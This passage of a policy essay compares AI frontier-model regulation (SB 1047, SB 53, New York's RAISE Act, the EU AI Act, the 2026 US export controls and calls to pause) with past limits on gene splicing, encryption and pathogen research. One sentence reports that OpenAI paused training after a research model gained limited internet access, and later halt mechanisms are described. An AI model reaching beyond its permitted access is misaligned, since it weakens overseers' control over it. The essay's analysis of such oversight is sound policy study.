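Events have partly supported Newsom, since a rule on the largest models would have missed some of the danger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones, after a training run far below the bill's threshold. But the model that most alarmed the American government, in 2026, came from Anthropic, one of the few companies Wiener's bill was meant to cover.

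Because the law never took effect, nobody can test the forecasts that it would do serious damage. Li and OpenAI can believe they averted that damage, while Wiener's supporters can believe there would have been none.

### What California and New York kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend something better. The group included Li, the best-known academic opponent of the vetoed bill. Their report of June 2025 favoured openness over liability, recommending that developers publish their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener wrote these ideas into a new bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

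New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it to resemble California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models |
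|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers spending over $100 million on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Large developers, defined much as in California | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission names |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft |
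| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest penalty | 30 percent of the training computing cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | Never | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

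SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty to withhold a dangerous model, its outside audits and its shutdown requirement, all of which could have stopped a release. It lets a company write its own safety rules but legally requires the company to follow them.

The first well-known complaint under a law that makes companies obey their own documents came in February 2026. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for systems with strong hacking ability. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only when a model also had a high degree of independence, and that its framework's wording was ambiguous. Such a law gives companies a reason to write vague documents, and this dispute was an early example of that problem.

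The warnings of an exodus did not come true under SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and new models are coming out faster. This is little evidence about what SB 1047 would have done, since it was much stricter, but it weakens the claim that any state law on frontier models would threaten the industry. RAISE can't be judged yet because it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

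### Europe's general-purpose rules

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. Ng favoured this approach, but the release of ChatGPT revealed a gap in it, because a general-purpose model has no single use. The European Parliament added duties for the makers of such models in 2023.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's draft AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and it never did. In June more than 150 executives, including LeCun, warned in an open letter that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and drive companies away. The companies mostly stayed. It is still unclear whether the Act has made Europe less competitive, since European companies were far behind American ones before it existed.

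Late in 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. They failed, but the final text left the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. Bengio chaired the group that worked on the most serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

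The European Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge the rules. One drawback appeared earlier, in 2024, when Meta kept a new image-processing model from European customers. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, although its main objection was to data protection law.

### The fight over state laws

Like the universities in the gene-splicing dispute of 1977, many AI companies and investors wanted federal law to override state and local rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposed the ban in the *New York Times*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

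The White House then tried to reach the same end without Congress. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The law firm Orrick's briefing *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) noted that the order also revived the failed bill's idea of withholding some federal money from states with laws the administration disliked. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the president also asked for legislation. He did so after a leaked draft of the order had drawn objections from members of Congress, including some Republicans, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

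The administration's main argument was that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies in a race they had to win. It is not yet clear whether this forecast is right, but so far the states' rules have become more alike. New York dropped the stricter parts of its bill to match California.

Companies and investors also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a former software engineer who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Most of the money in this dispute came from businesses that would be subject to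 the rules or from their investors, whereas the biologists' lobby of 1977 had consisted of scientific societies and universities.

### What researchers and the public want

Famous scientists on both sides claimed to speak for the field, but surveys give a better idea of what researchers think. The most useful comparison is in the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the second half of 2024, Pew questioned 1,013 Americans who had written for or spoken at AI conferences, and more than 5,000 other adults. It asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough.

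| Survey | Question | AI researchers or experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2024 | Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
| Pew, 2024 | Government will go too far | 30% | 21% |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Governments should regulate AI with subjective experience immediately | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed | 66% agreed |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Governments should never regulate it | 78% disagreed | 70% disagreed |
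| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% agreed | 85% agreed |

The second survey, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues' *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), covered 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults. Its questions about government concerned only AI systems that can feel or perceive, which most respondents thought did not yet exist. Each person also saw only half of the statements, so the survey is weak evidence about laws like SB 1047. But unlike Pew's broad question, it shows that hardly any researchers thought there should never be regulation, and that they were much less willing than the public to support immediate or strict rules. Two-thirds of them opposed an outright ban on building such systems, compared with 41 percent of the public.

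Neither result shows how the whole profession would vote on a particular bill, because the people who respond are those who care enough to do so. When Katja Grace and her colleagues repeated their survey of forecasts in late 2023, they received 2,778 responses, a response rate of about 15 percent. More than 70 percent of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, but Grace and her colleagues did not ask whether they wanted laws.

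People outside the field are more consistent. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" The average answer in every country was well on the side of agreement. When choosing between pairs of invented policies, respondents preferred those that put safety ahead of innovation by a margin of 12 percentage points. This preference was clear in the United States but weak in China, where it might have been due to chance.

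These figures undercut the common claims that the researchers who attacked SB 1047 spoke for a field opposed to regulation and that the politicians who proposed limits invented the public demand for them.

### The controls of June 2026

The strongest American limit on AI models came from an administration that had promised to remove them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company restricted access to it. Within four months federal officials were deciding when companies could release their best models:

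- On 2 June President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".
- On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, Anthropic's public model. The controls barred foreigners from using them. A company that cannot check the nationality of every user has few ways to comply, which is probably why both models disappeared for everyone.
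- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news".
- On 1 July Anthropic's models returned, and a week later officials approved the general release of GPT-5.6.
- Early in August the administration finished the framework but did not publish it.

Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argued that these steps amounted to a licensing system that Congress had never approved. He accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, but objected that no one outside the government could check, and that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's terms for military use. In October, his *The Many Open Questions* (2026) added that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.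 The center is close to the Democrats, but the sequence of events supports Conner, because an order that forbids licensing is hard to reconcile with a company waiting for permission to release its product.

Other critics of the June order disagreed about the remedy. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the order outlined a workable system but should have been compulsory. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objected that it relied on broad presidential discretion and avoided the ordinary rulemaking process, which includes published drafts and appeals to the courts. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that some technology companies had begun to miss Biden's rules.

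Both sides of the argument over SB 1047 could claim to have been right. Opponents had feared giving officials power over releases. Supporters could answer that a statute would have included published thresholds and a judge to decide disputes, which the actual limit lacked. The cryptographers' victories may offer a defence, because courts held in 1999 and 2000 that source code is speech. However, a model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training that no person writes or reads. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech safeguards into any licensing system.

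Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by a private intelligence firm, warned that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Whether they will is still unclear. The controls kept Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days and delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 by 12 days. These delays were too short to give anyone the lead, but repeated or longer ones might.

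### Calls to prohibit or slow the work

Some researchers wanted far more than licensing. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Unlike the 2023 letter, it set no end date and gave conditions that someone could, at least in principle, check. More than 134,000 people have signed it, including Hinton and Bengio, but no government has adopted it.

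*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, was signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement three years earlier. The employees wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it, and that no company or country would slow down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, so that the option would exist if needed. Many news reports, including ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented this as a stronger demand that the government slow AI development.

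In 2026 senior scientists and one chief executive asked the government for the means to restrain their own companies, which is unusual in the history of these disputes. They cited competition, normally an argument against a limit, as a reason for one, since a limit that binds everybody removes the fear of falling behind. In 1977, by contrast, the biologists who wanted a strict federal law were a minority, and their universities lobbied against them.

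### Companies pause themselves

Two companies then halted some of their own work. One of them, OpenAI, announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed, would have required a similar ability.

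On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January. The company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

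Amodei also proposed what a federal law should contain:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic already allows this.
4. A speed limit would stop AI systems from taking over the whole job of improving their successors.
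5. Government and industry would together control the pace of the most advanced work.

He wanted this law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and said that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Most of the industry had sought the opposite since 2025.

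Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Mowshowitz doubted Anthropic's strategy of leading the race and setting a good example. He thought that even Anthropic's standards were far too low, and that the company sped everyone up by staying in front.

The sharpest criticism was that a six-week delay would achieve little. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for a group of AI forecasters, reported a model in which the delay put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect was so small because, in the model, Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continued during the delay. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how research leads to new abilities, but it is hard to dispute that delaying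 one training run at one company slows the field much less than it slows that company.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI systems safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and wants to slow down without stopping. Lifland thinks making these systems safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China will last, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing the lead. Neither forecast can be confirmed yet. Anthropic expects to begin the delayed training run in January 2027.

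## Which predictions about regulation came true

Amodei and Lifland will have to wait years to learn which of them is right about slowing AI, but many older forecasts can now be checked. The table below shows how sixteen forecasts and warnings did on the four tests. Only two AI forecasts are settled enough to include, and both are only partly settled.

| Speaker | Framing | Forecast or warning | Danger real? | Limit adopted? | Forecast damage done? | Did it last? |
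|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardella, 1962 | Hysteria | American research did not need the Nuremberg Code | Yes | Not at Harvard | None forecast | – |
| Beecher, 1966 | Prudence | Respected researchers were endangering patients | Yes | Yes | None forecast | Yes |
| Barnard, 1968 | Competition | A commission would make American surgeons fall behind | Yes | Only to study and advise | No | No |
| Berg and colleagues, 1974 | Prudence | Some spliced organisms might be dangerous | No, in ordinary work | Yes | None forecast | Yes, much relaxed |
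| Vellucci, 1976 | Prudence | Something might crawl out of Harvard's laboratory | No | Yes | None forecast | Yes |
| Watson, 1977 | Hysteria | The alarm over gene splicing was a blunder | No, in ordinary work | Yes | None forecast | Yes, much relaxed |
| Halvorson, 1977 | Hysteria | Splicing had made no bacteria more harmful, and Kennedy's bill would create a costly bureaucracy | No, in ordinary work | No | Untested | – |
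| Klerman, 1979 | Prudence | A leaked interview could stigmatise someone for life | Rarely | Yes | None forecast | Yes |
| Inman, 1979 | Prudence | Open papers on codes would endanger the country | Less than he feared | Voluntary review only | None forecast | About ten years |
| Pool, 1980 | Freedom | Review boards would censor social research | Rarely | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Davida, 1981 | Freedom | Voluntary review of code papers would become compulsory | Less than Inman feared | Voluntary review only | None forecast | About ten years |
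| White House, 1993 | Prudence | Encryption would help criminals | Yes, many years later | Clipper, as a voluntary standard | None forecast | No |
| Cryptographers, 1990s | None of the four | Export limits would weaken everyone's security | Yes, many years later | Yes | Yes | Mostly lifted in 2000 |
| Software companies, 1990s | Competition | Export limits would cost billions of dollars | Yes, many years later | Yes | Unclear | Mostly lifted in 2000 |
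| Altman, 2023 | Competition | OpenAI might have to leave Europe | Open | Yes | No | In force since 2025 |
| Ng, 2023 | Hysteria | Only governments could enforce an AI pause, which would slow innovation | Open | No | Untested | – |

### What the framings predicted

People who called a limit hysterical were not reliably right about the danger. Watson and Halvorson were right about gene splicing, Gardella was badly wrong about medical experiments, and Ng's case is open. Watson and Halvorson were talking about the same bacteria, so they count as one success and Gardella as one failure. Halvorson could point to four years of experiments. Gardella had not surveyed how American doctors treated their subjects, and when Beecher did, he found the abuses in the doctors' own papers.

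People who dismissed calls for regulation as hysteria have a worse record when predicting the damage regulation would do. None of those forecasts has been confirmed, mostly because the forecasters won, and neither Kennedy's bill nor an AI pause took effect. The closest test of Halvorson's forecast is Britain, where legal controls on gene splicing did not cripple the research.

Seven of the sixteen speakers predicted harm, under various framings. Only the cryptographers were clearly right, and Pool was right in part. The most accurate predictions described exactly how the harm would happen. The cryptographers expected weak keys to end up in products that everybody used, and Pool expected universities to demand approval for research that the government had exempted. Barnard and Altman made vaguer, more dramatic predictions, which were wrong. The competition framing has the weakest record of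 the four, with no clear success in three predictions.

Officials' warnings were no more accurate than researchers'. Only one of the officials' four warnings, the White House's, came true, and that took more than twenty years. Researchers gave two warnings, and Beecher's came true. Diffie and Hellman were also right in 1977 that the government's 56-bit keys were too short, though they were not arguing about a limit on research. Inman misjudged the timing even though he had secret evidence that none of the others could see.

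Allan Mazur of Syracuse University tested a larger set of alarms, 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected in a 1977 book. They included thalidomide, asbestos, DDT and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, according to RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004). Using three decades of later science, Mazur decided that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. He then looked for signs that a reader could have used at the time to tell the valid warnings from the others.

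Mazur found that warnings were true more often when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or a citizens' group, J. W. Anderson reported in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources. They were also true more often when they appeared alone than when the news was already full of other scares. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were "no more or less likely to be valid" than the rest.

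The finding about hype is the best evidence against using the hysteria framing to make predictions, because an excited public debate is almost no guide to whether the danger exists. Mazur's other signs work less well on the disputes over research. Beecher, who published in a leading medical journal, was right, and Vellucci, a politician, was wrong, but the Berg group's letter had the backing of the National Academy of Sciences and the harms it described did not occur. Anderson also pointed out that Rachel Carson's warning about DDT, which helped to start the modern environmental movement, had neither sign, since she was a writer outside any research institution and her readers remembered several recent scares.

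### Victims, tests and stakes

The best sign that a danger was real was that somebody could already point to victims, as Beecher could. Nobody could name a person whom spliced bacteria had made ill, and Klerman could not point to an interview that had ruined someone's life. But a lack of victims is weaker evidence than their presence, because a truly new danger never has victims at the start. In 1993 few criminals had used strong encryption to defeat the police, but by 2019 it was blocking hundreds of American wiretaps a year.

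When researchers could test a danger cheaply, the argument about it ended sooner, whichever side was right. Rowe and Martin's experiments on mice supported the biologists who thought the fear of spliced viruses was exaggerated, and the machine that cracked DES supported the critics of short keys. But evidence does not always decide the rule. Officials narrowed the exemption for interviews in 1991, although nothing suggested that the looser rules had done harm.

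People also tended to discount harm that would fall on somebody else. Harvard's doctors thought the Nuremberg Code unnecessary, but their patients would have suffered if they were wrong. The NSA pushed for shorter encryption keys, which left civilians with weaker protection. The gene splicers had more reason to be careful, because an escaped organism would probably have infected their own laboratory staff first, and their confidence in 1977 held up. But they were also right about the risk to Cambridge residents, who could have been infected too, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

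Self-interest distorted forecasts of the harm regulation would do more than it distorted judgments of danger. Barnard, Altman and the software companies all stood to lose from the limits they opposed, and events have not confirmed any of their forecasts. The cryptographers also had a stake, but they were right. Warning of danger against one's own interest was a sign of sincerity but not of accuracy. Beecher criticised his own profession and was right, while Berg's group gave up experiments that some of them wanted to do, over a danger that turned out to be small.

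How much people stood to lose from a limit also helps explain whether it took effect. Kennedy's bill, the Clipper chip and SB 1047 all faced opponents with enough money or members to organise, and all failed. The 1966 order on committee review left universities in charge of their own committees, and none refused to comply.

Rules that officials could easily revise did the least lasting damage. NIH exempted most gene-splicing experiments within five years of issuing its guidelines. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, noted that NIH had tightened the guidelines in some areas and relaxed them in others, and that companies without NIH money had followed them voluntarily. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines. The draft described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biological hazards and cut "red tape for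 low-risk research".

The effects of export controls on encryption were harder to undo, because weak keys stayed in companies' software long after the government had lifted most of the controls.

### How often precaution is mistaken

Critics of precaution argue that it leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter they wrote for the European Environment Agency, checked 88 cases that such critics had called false alarms. They accepted a case only if it met two conditions. A regulator had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to give scientists at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk was not there. They sorted the 88 as follows:

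- 28 were real risks, such as acid rain, or lung cancer from other people's smoke.
- 32 were still undecided, such as brain tumours from mobile phones.
- 11 were alarms on which no regulator had acted, such as the claim that a measles vaccine caused autism.
- 7 were cases in which the critics had considered only part of the risk, as with nuclear power.
- 6 were trade-offs in which removing one risk would create another. Nitrites in cured meat may cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism.
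- 4 were false alarms: swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, and a disease of maize.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking justified precautions. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) disputed how an earlier journal version of their study (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) had classified risks. He objected that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. He argued that with such criteria they could have missed false alarms.

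His objection matters because the rate of false alarms depends on how the cases are labeled. Four false alarms in 88 cases is one in 22, but if the undecided cases and the other disputed categories are left out, it is four in 32, or one in eight. Hansen and Tickner also classed monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although they took it from a list of alleged false alarms that included Mazur's. They admitted that other researchers might code the cases differently, and printed their label for every case so that anyone could check.

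Neither figure shows how often regulators make mistakes, because critics had picked the cases to make a point. The claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers has a similar weakness. The agency's earlier volume on missed dangers included only cases in which governments had failed to act on a warning, so it can't show how common such failures are.

The 88 cases include genetically modified organisms, listed as "undecided", but not gene splicing. The NIH guidelines of 1976 seem to meet both of Hansen and Tickner's conditions for a false alarm, at least for experiments with the weakened laboratory bacteria, which would make the guidelines a fifth false alarm. The guidelines also fit the finding that false alarms mostly cost money and time.

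The swine flu case shows that precaution can injure people. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and one died. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and many thought there was little to lose. About 40 million people received the vaccine. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, including six deaths. The government stopped the programme, and the epidemic never came. A halt to experiments cannot injure people in the same way, though it can delay a treatment they need.

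### Why outcomes mislead

A good rule may prevent the harm that would have shown it was needed, as in the example of Dr Varga's mould. This is less of a problem in judging predictions about gene splicing, because the NIH relaxed its rules and people could see what happened under looser ones. Universities have never dropped review of medical experiments to make the same comparison, and few people would want them to.

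The forecasts people remember are not typical either. Barnard's boast that Americans would never catch up with him and Vellucci's reference to Frankenstein have survived because they are quotable. An official who correctly predicted in 1976 that the new rules would cause a modest delay would have been less newsworthy. The sixteen forecasts in the table therefore probably include too many extreme ones, which are more likely to be wrong.

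Four histories are too few to estimate how often such warnings come true. One of the dangers was plainly real, one was mostly not, one was real but came late, and one is undecided. Even if the four were a random sample, and two had proved real and two had not, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. Mazur's larger set has the same problem to a lesser degree. A random sample with 18 true warnings out of 31 would fit a true rate between roughly 40 and 75 percent, and his sample was not random.

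Looking back for patterns adds another risk, because anyone who searches a few cases for long enough will find something they have in common. It helps to try the pattern on cases that played no part in forming it. The four histories suggest three expectations:

- If nobody can test a danger cheaply, officials will not relax the rule as they did for gene splicing.
- If few organised people stand to lose from a limit, it will come into force quickly.
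- People who would have to live with the limit will forecast more damage than it does.

### The bird-flu pause and its sequel

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird-flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a sixty-day pause in this kind of work. They maintained that the experiments were safe and important, and said they wanted time to explain them. They later extended the pause to a year.

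Nobody had caught an altered virus, and no one could ethically test whether it spread between people. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory working with such a virus for one year had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that an escape leading to further infections would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of millions, but the lack of any known outbreak since then is little help in choosing between them, because even at a risk of 1 in 1,000, a hundred laboratory-years would pass without a pandemic about nine times out of ten.

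The first expectation has held so far. The researchers ended their pause in January 2013. In October 2014, after accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make flu and two related kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. In 2016, *Self-Regulation of Science*, by Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, listed this moratorium as one sign that scientists could not regulate themselves, and contrasted it with the success of the gene-splicing guidelines. Officials lifted the moratorium in December 2017 and reviewed such projects case by case. The Covid-19 pandemic then revived the fear of laboratory accidents, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend such projects again.

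The strictest limit came in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or escaping immunity, if the result could seriously harm society. A single government-wide body will review projects that might fall under this ban. The policy does not ban privately funded work, which would take an act of Congress, but universities with federal grants must report it. A researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result of this kind can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

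The second expectation was less accurate. Flu laboratories are few, but the limit took fourteen years to reach this form, and the science lobby was large enough to object. The American Society for Microbiology predicted that the policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, used the argument for prudence against the limit by calling prohibition a risk.

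Some supporters of tighter rules were unhappy too. According to a Chinese report, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), Lipsitch thought the policy could prove both too loose and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, accused the government of trying to frighten researchers away from infectious disease altogether. Their complaint about vagueness has some basis, since researchers must decide for themselves whether a project might qualify and must consider risks that are "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc."

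It will take years to learn whether the forecasts of damage are exaggerated, because the real test is the next serious outbreak. Some harm is already visible. The 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold until agencies write detailed rules and set up the reviews, and Huxiu reported that about half concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so these projects are very different from the ferret experiments.

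### The warning against mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. In principle, chemists could build a bacterium with every part reversed. Much of the immune system, and the viruses that keep bacteria in check, recognise their targets by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and spread.

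In December 2024 more than thirty scientists from ten countries warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, as Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reported. Five years earlier, about thirty biologists and ethicists had met to suggest projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were one of their favourites, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* in *MIT Technology Review*. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a lead author of the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up, much as Paul Berg gave up his experiment in 1971.

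The second expectation has held for mirror bacteria. Nobody sells them or has a laboratory that depends on them, and the limit arrived in nineteen months, when a footnote to the July 2026 policy added the creation of mirror organisms to the research that federal money may not support. Limits on gene splicing took slightly longer, from the scientists' letter of July 1974 to the NIH guidelines of June 1976. The mirror-organism ban is still far from complete, because it covers only American federal funding.

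Critics have mostly questioned how large the danger is. One told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the scientists had said too little about how the immune system might respond to a mirror infection and which drugs might work against it. Others worry about how much a ban would cover. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting medicines, and many more people would oppose a ban that included them.

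Researchers can safely test part of the warning by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, but a full test would need the bacterium itself, which the limit forbids. Rowe and Martin, by contrast, could put their spliced bacteria into mice inside a sealed laboratory, because they had good reason to think that the worst they might create was the natural virus. The first expectation therefore suggests that the limit will stay. The third expectation is hard to apply, since few people have predicted that much would be lost by not making mirror bacteria.

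Nobody will be able to test the predicted danger of mirror life for a long time. Glickstein (2026) estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years. If every country follows the advice not to create it, the warning will remain unproved.

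## How far the earlier cases apply to AI researchers

Writers on AI policy often return to the earlier disputes, especially the 1975 Asilomar conference, but draw conflicting advice from them. Some think such comparisons are a mistake. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) warn of an "analogy trap", in which officials treat AI as another product, platform or form of infrastructure and end up with overlapping and contradictory rules. Hatz (2025) is more hopeful in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that much of their value did not depend on the two being alike. Working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. Comparisons with biology and cryptography can help in the same way, as long as the differences are clear.

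### What historians and policy writers conclude

Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser argue in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (Issues in Science and Technology) that self-regulation by scientists is never enough. They call for people outside research to share in oversight and for regular reviews as a technology and its uses change. They base this on the Cambridge gene-splicing dispute and two older cases.

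In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. They refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries, so he proposed that journals register such papers but not publish them until it was safe. Some journals agreed. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that an American journal was printing fewer fission papers, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

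The other story is about the lie detector, which John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, developed in 1921. Scientists helped keep its unreliable results out of court, but they had no such influence over employers, who by 1983 were giving more than a million tests a year in hiring. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using the tests in hiring. Aidinoff and Kaiser see the same pattern in facial recognition, an AI technology that American police forces buy although no regulator sets standards for it. When a federal agency tested nearly 200 facial recognition programs, almost all made far more false matches for some groups than for others.

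Gene splicing fits Aidinoff and Kaiser's argument less well. The biologists kept to their halt, and the rules that a committee of their colleagues wrote for NIH turned out stricter than the danger required. Cambridge's extra rules made residents more willing to accept the laboratories, which later mattered to the industry, but there is no sign that the rules prevented an accident. Outsiders can also do worse than scientists. Aidinoff and Kaiser themselves describe how American officials used the postwar secrecy rules to silence critics, and they think excessive secrecy may have sped up the arms race.

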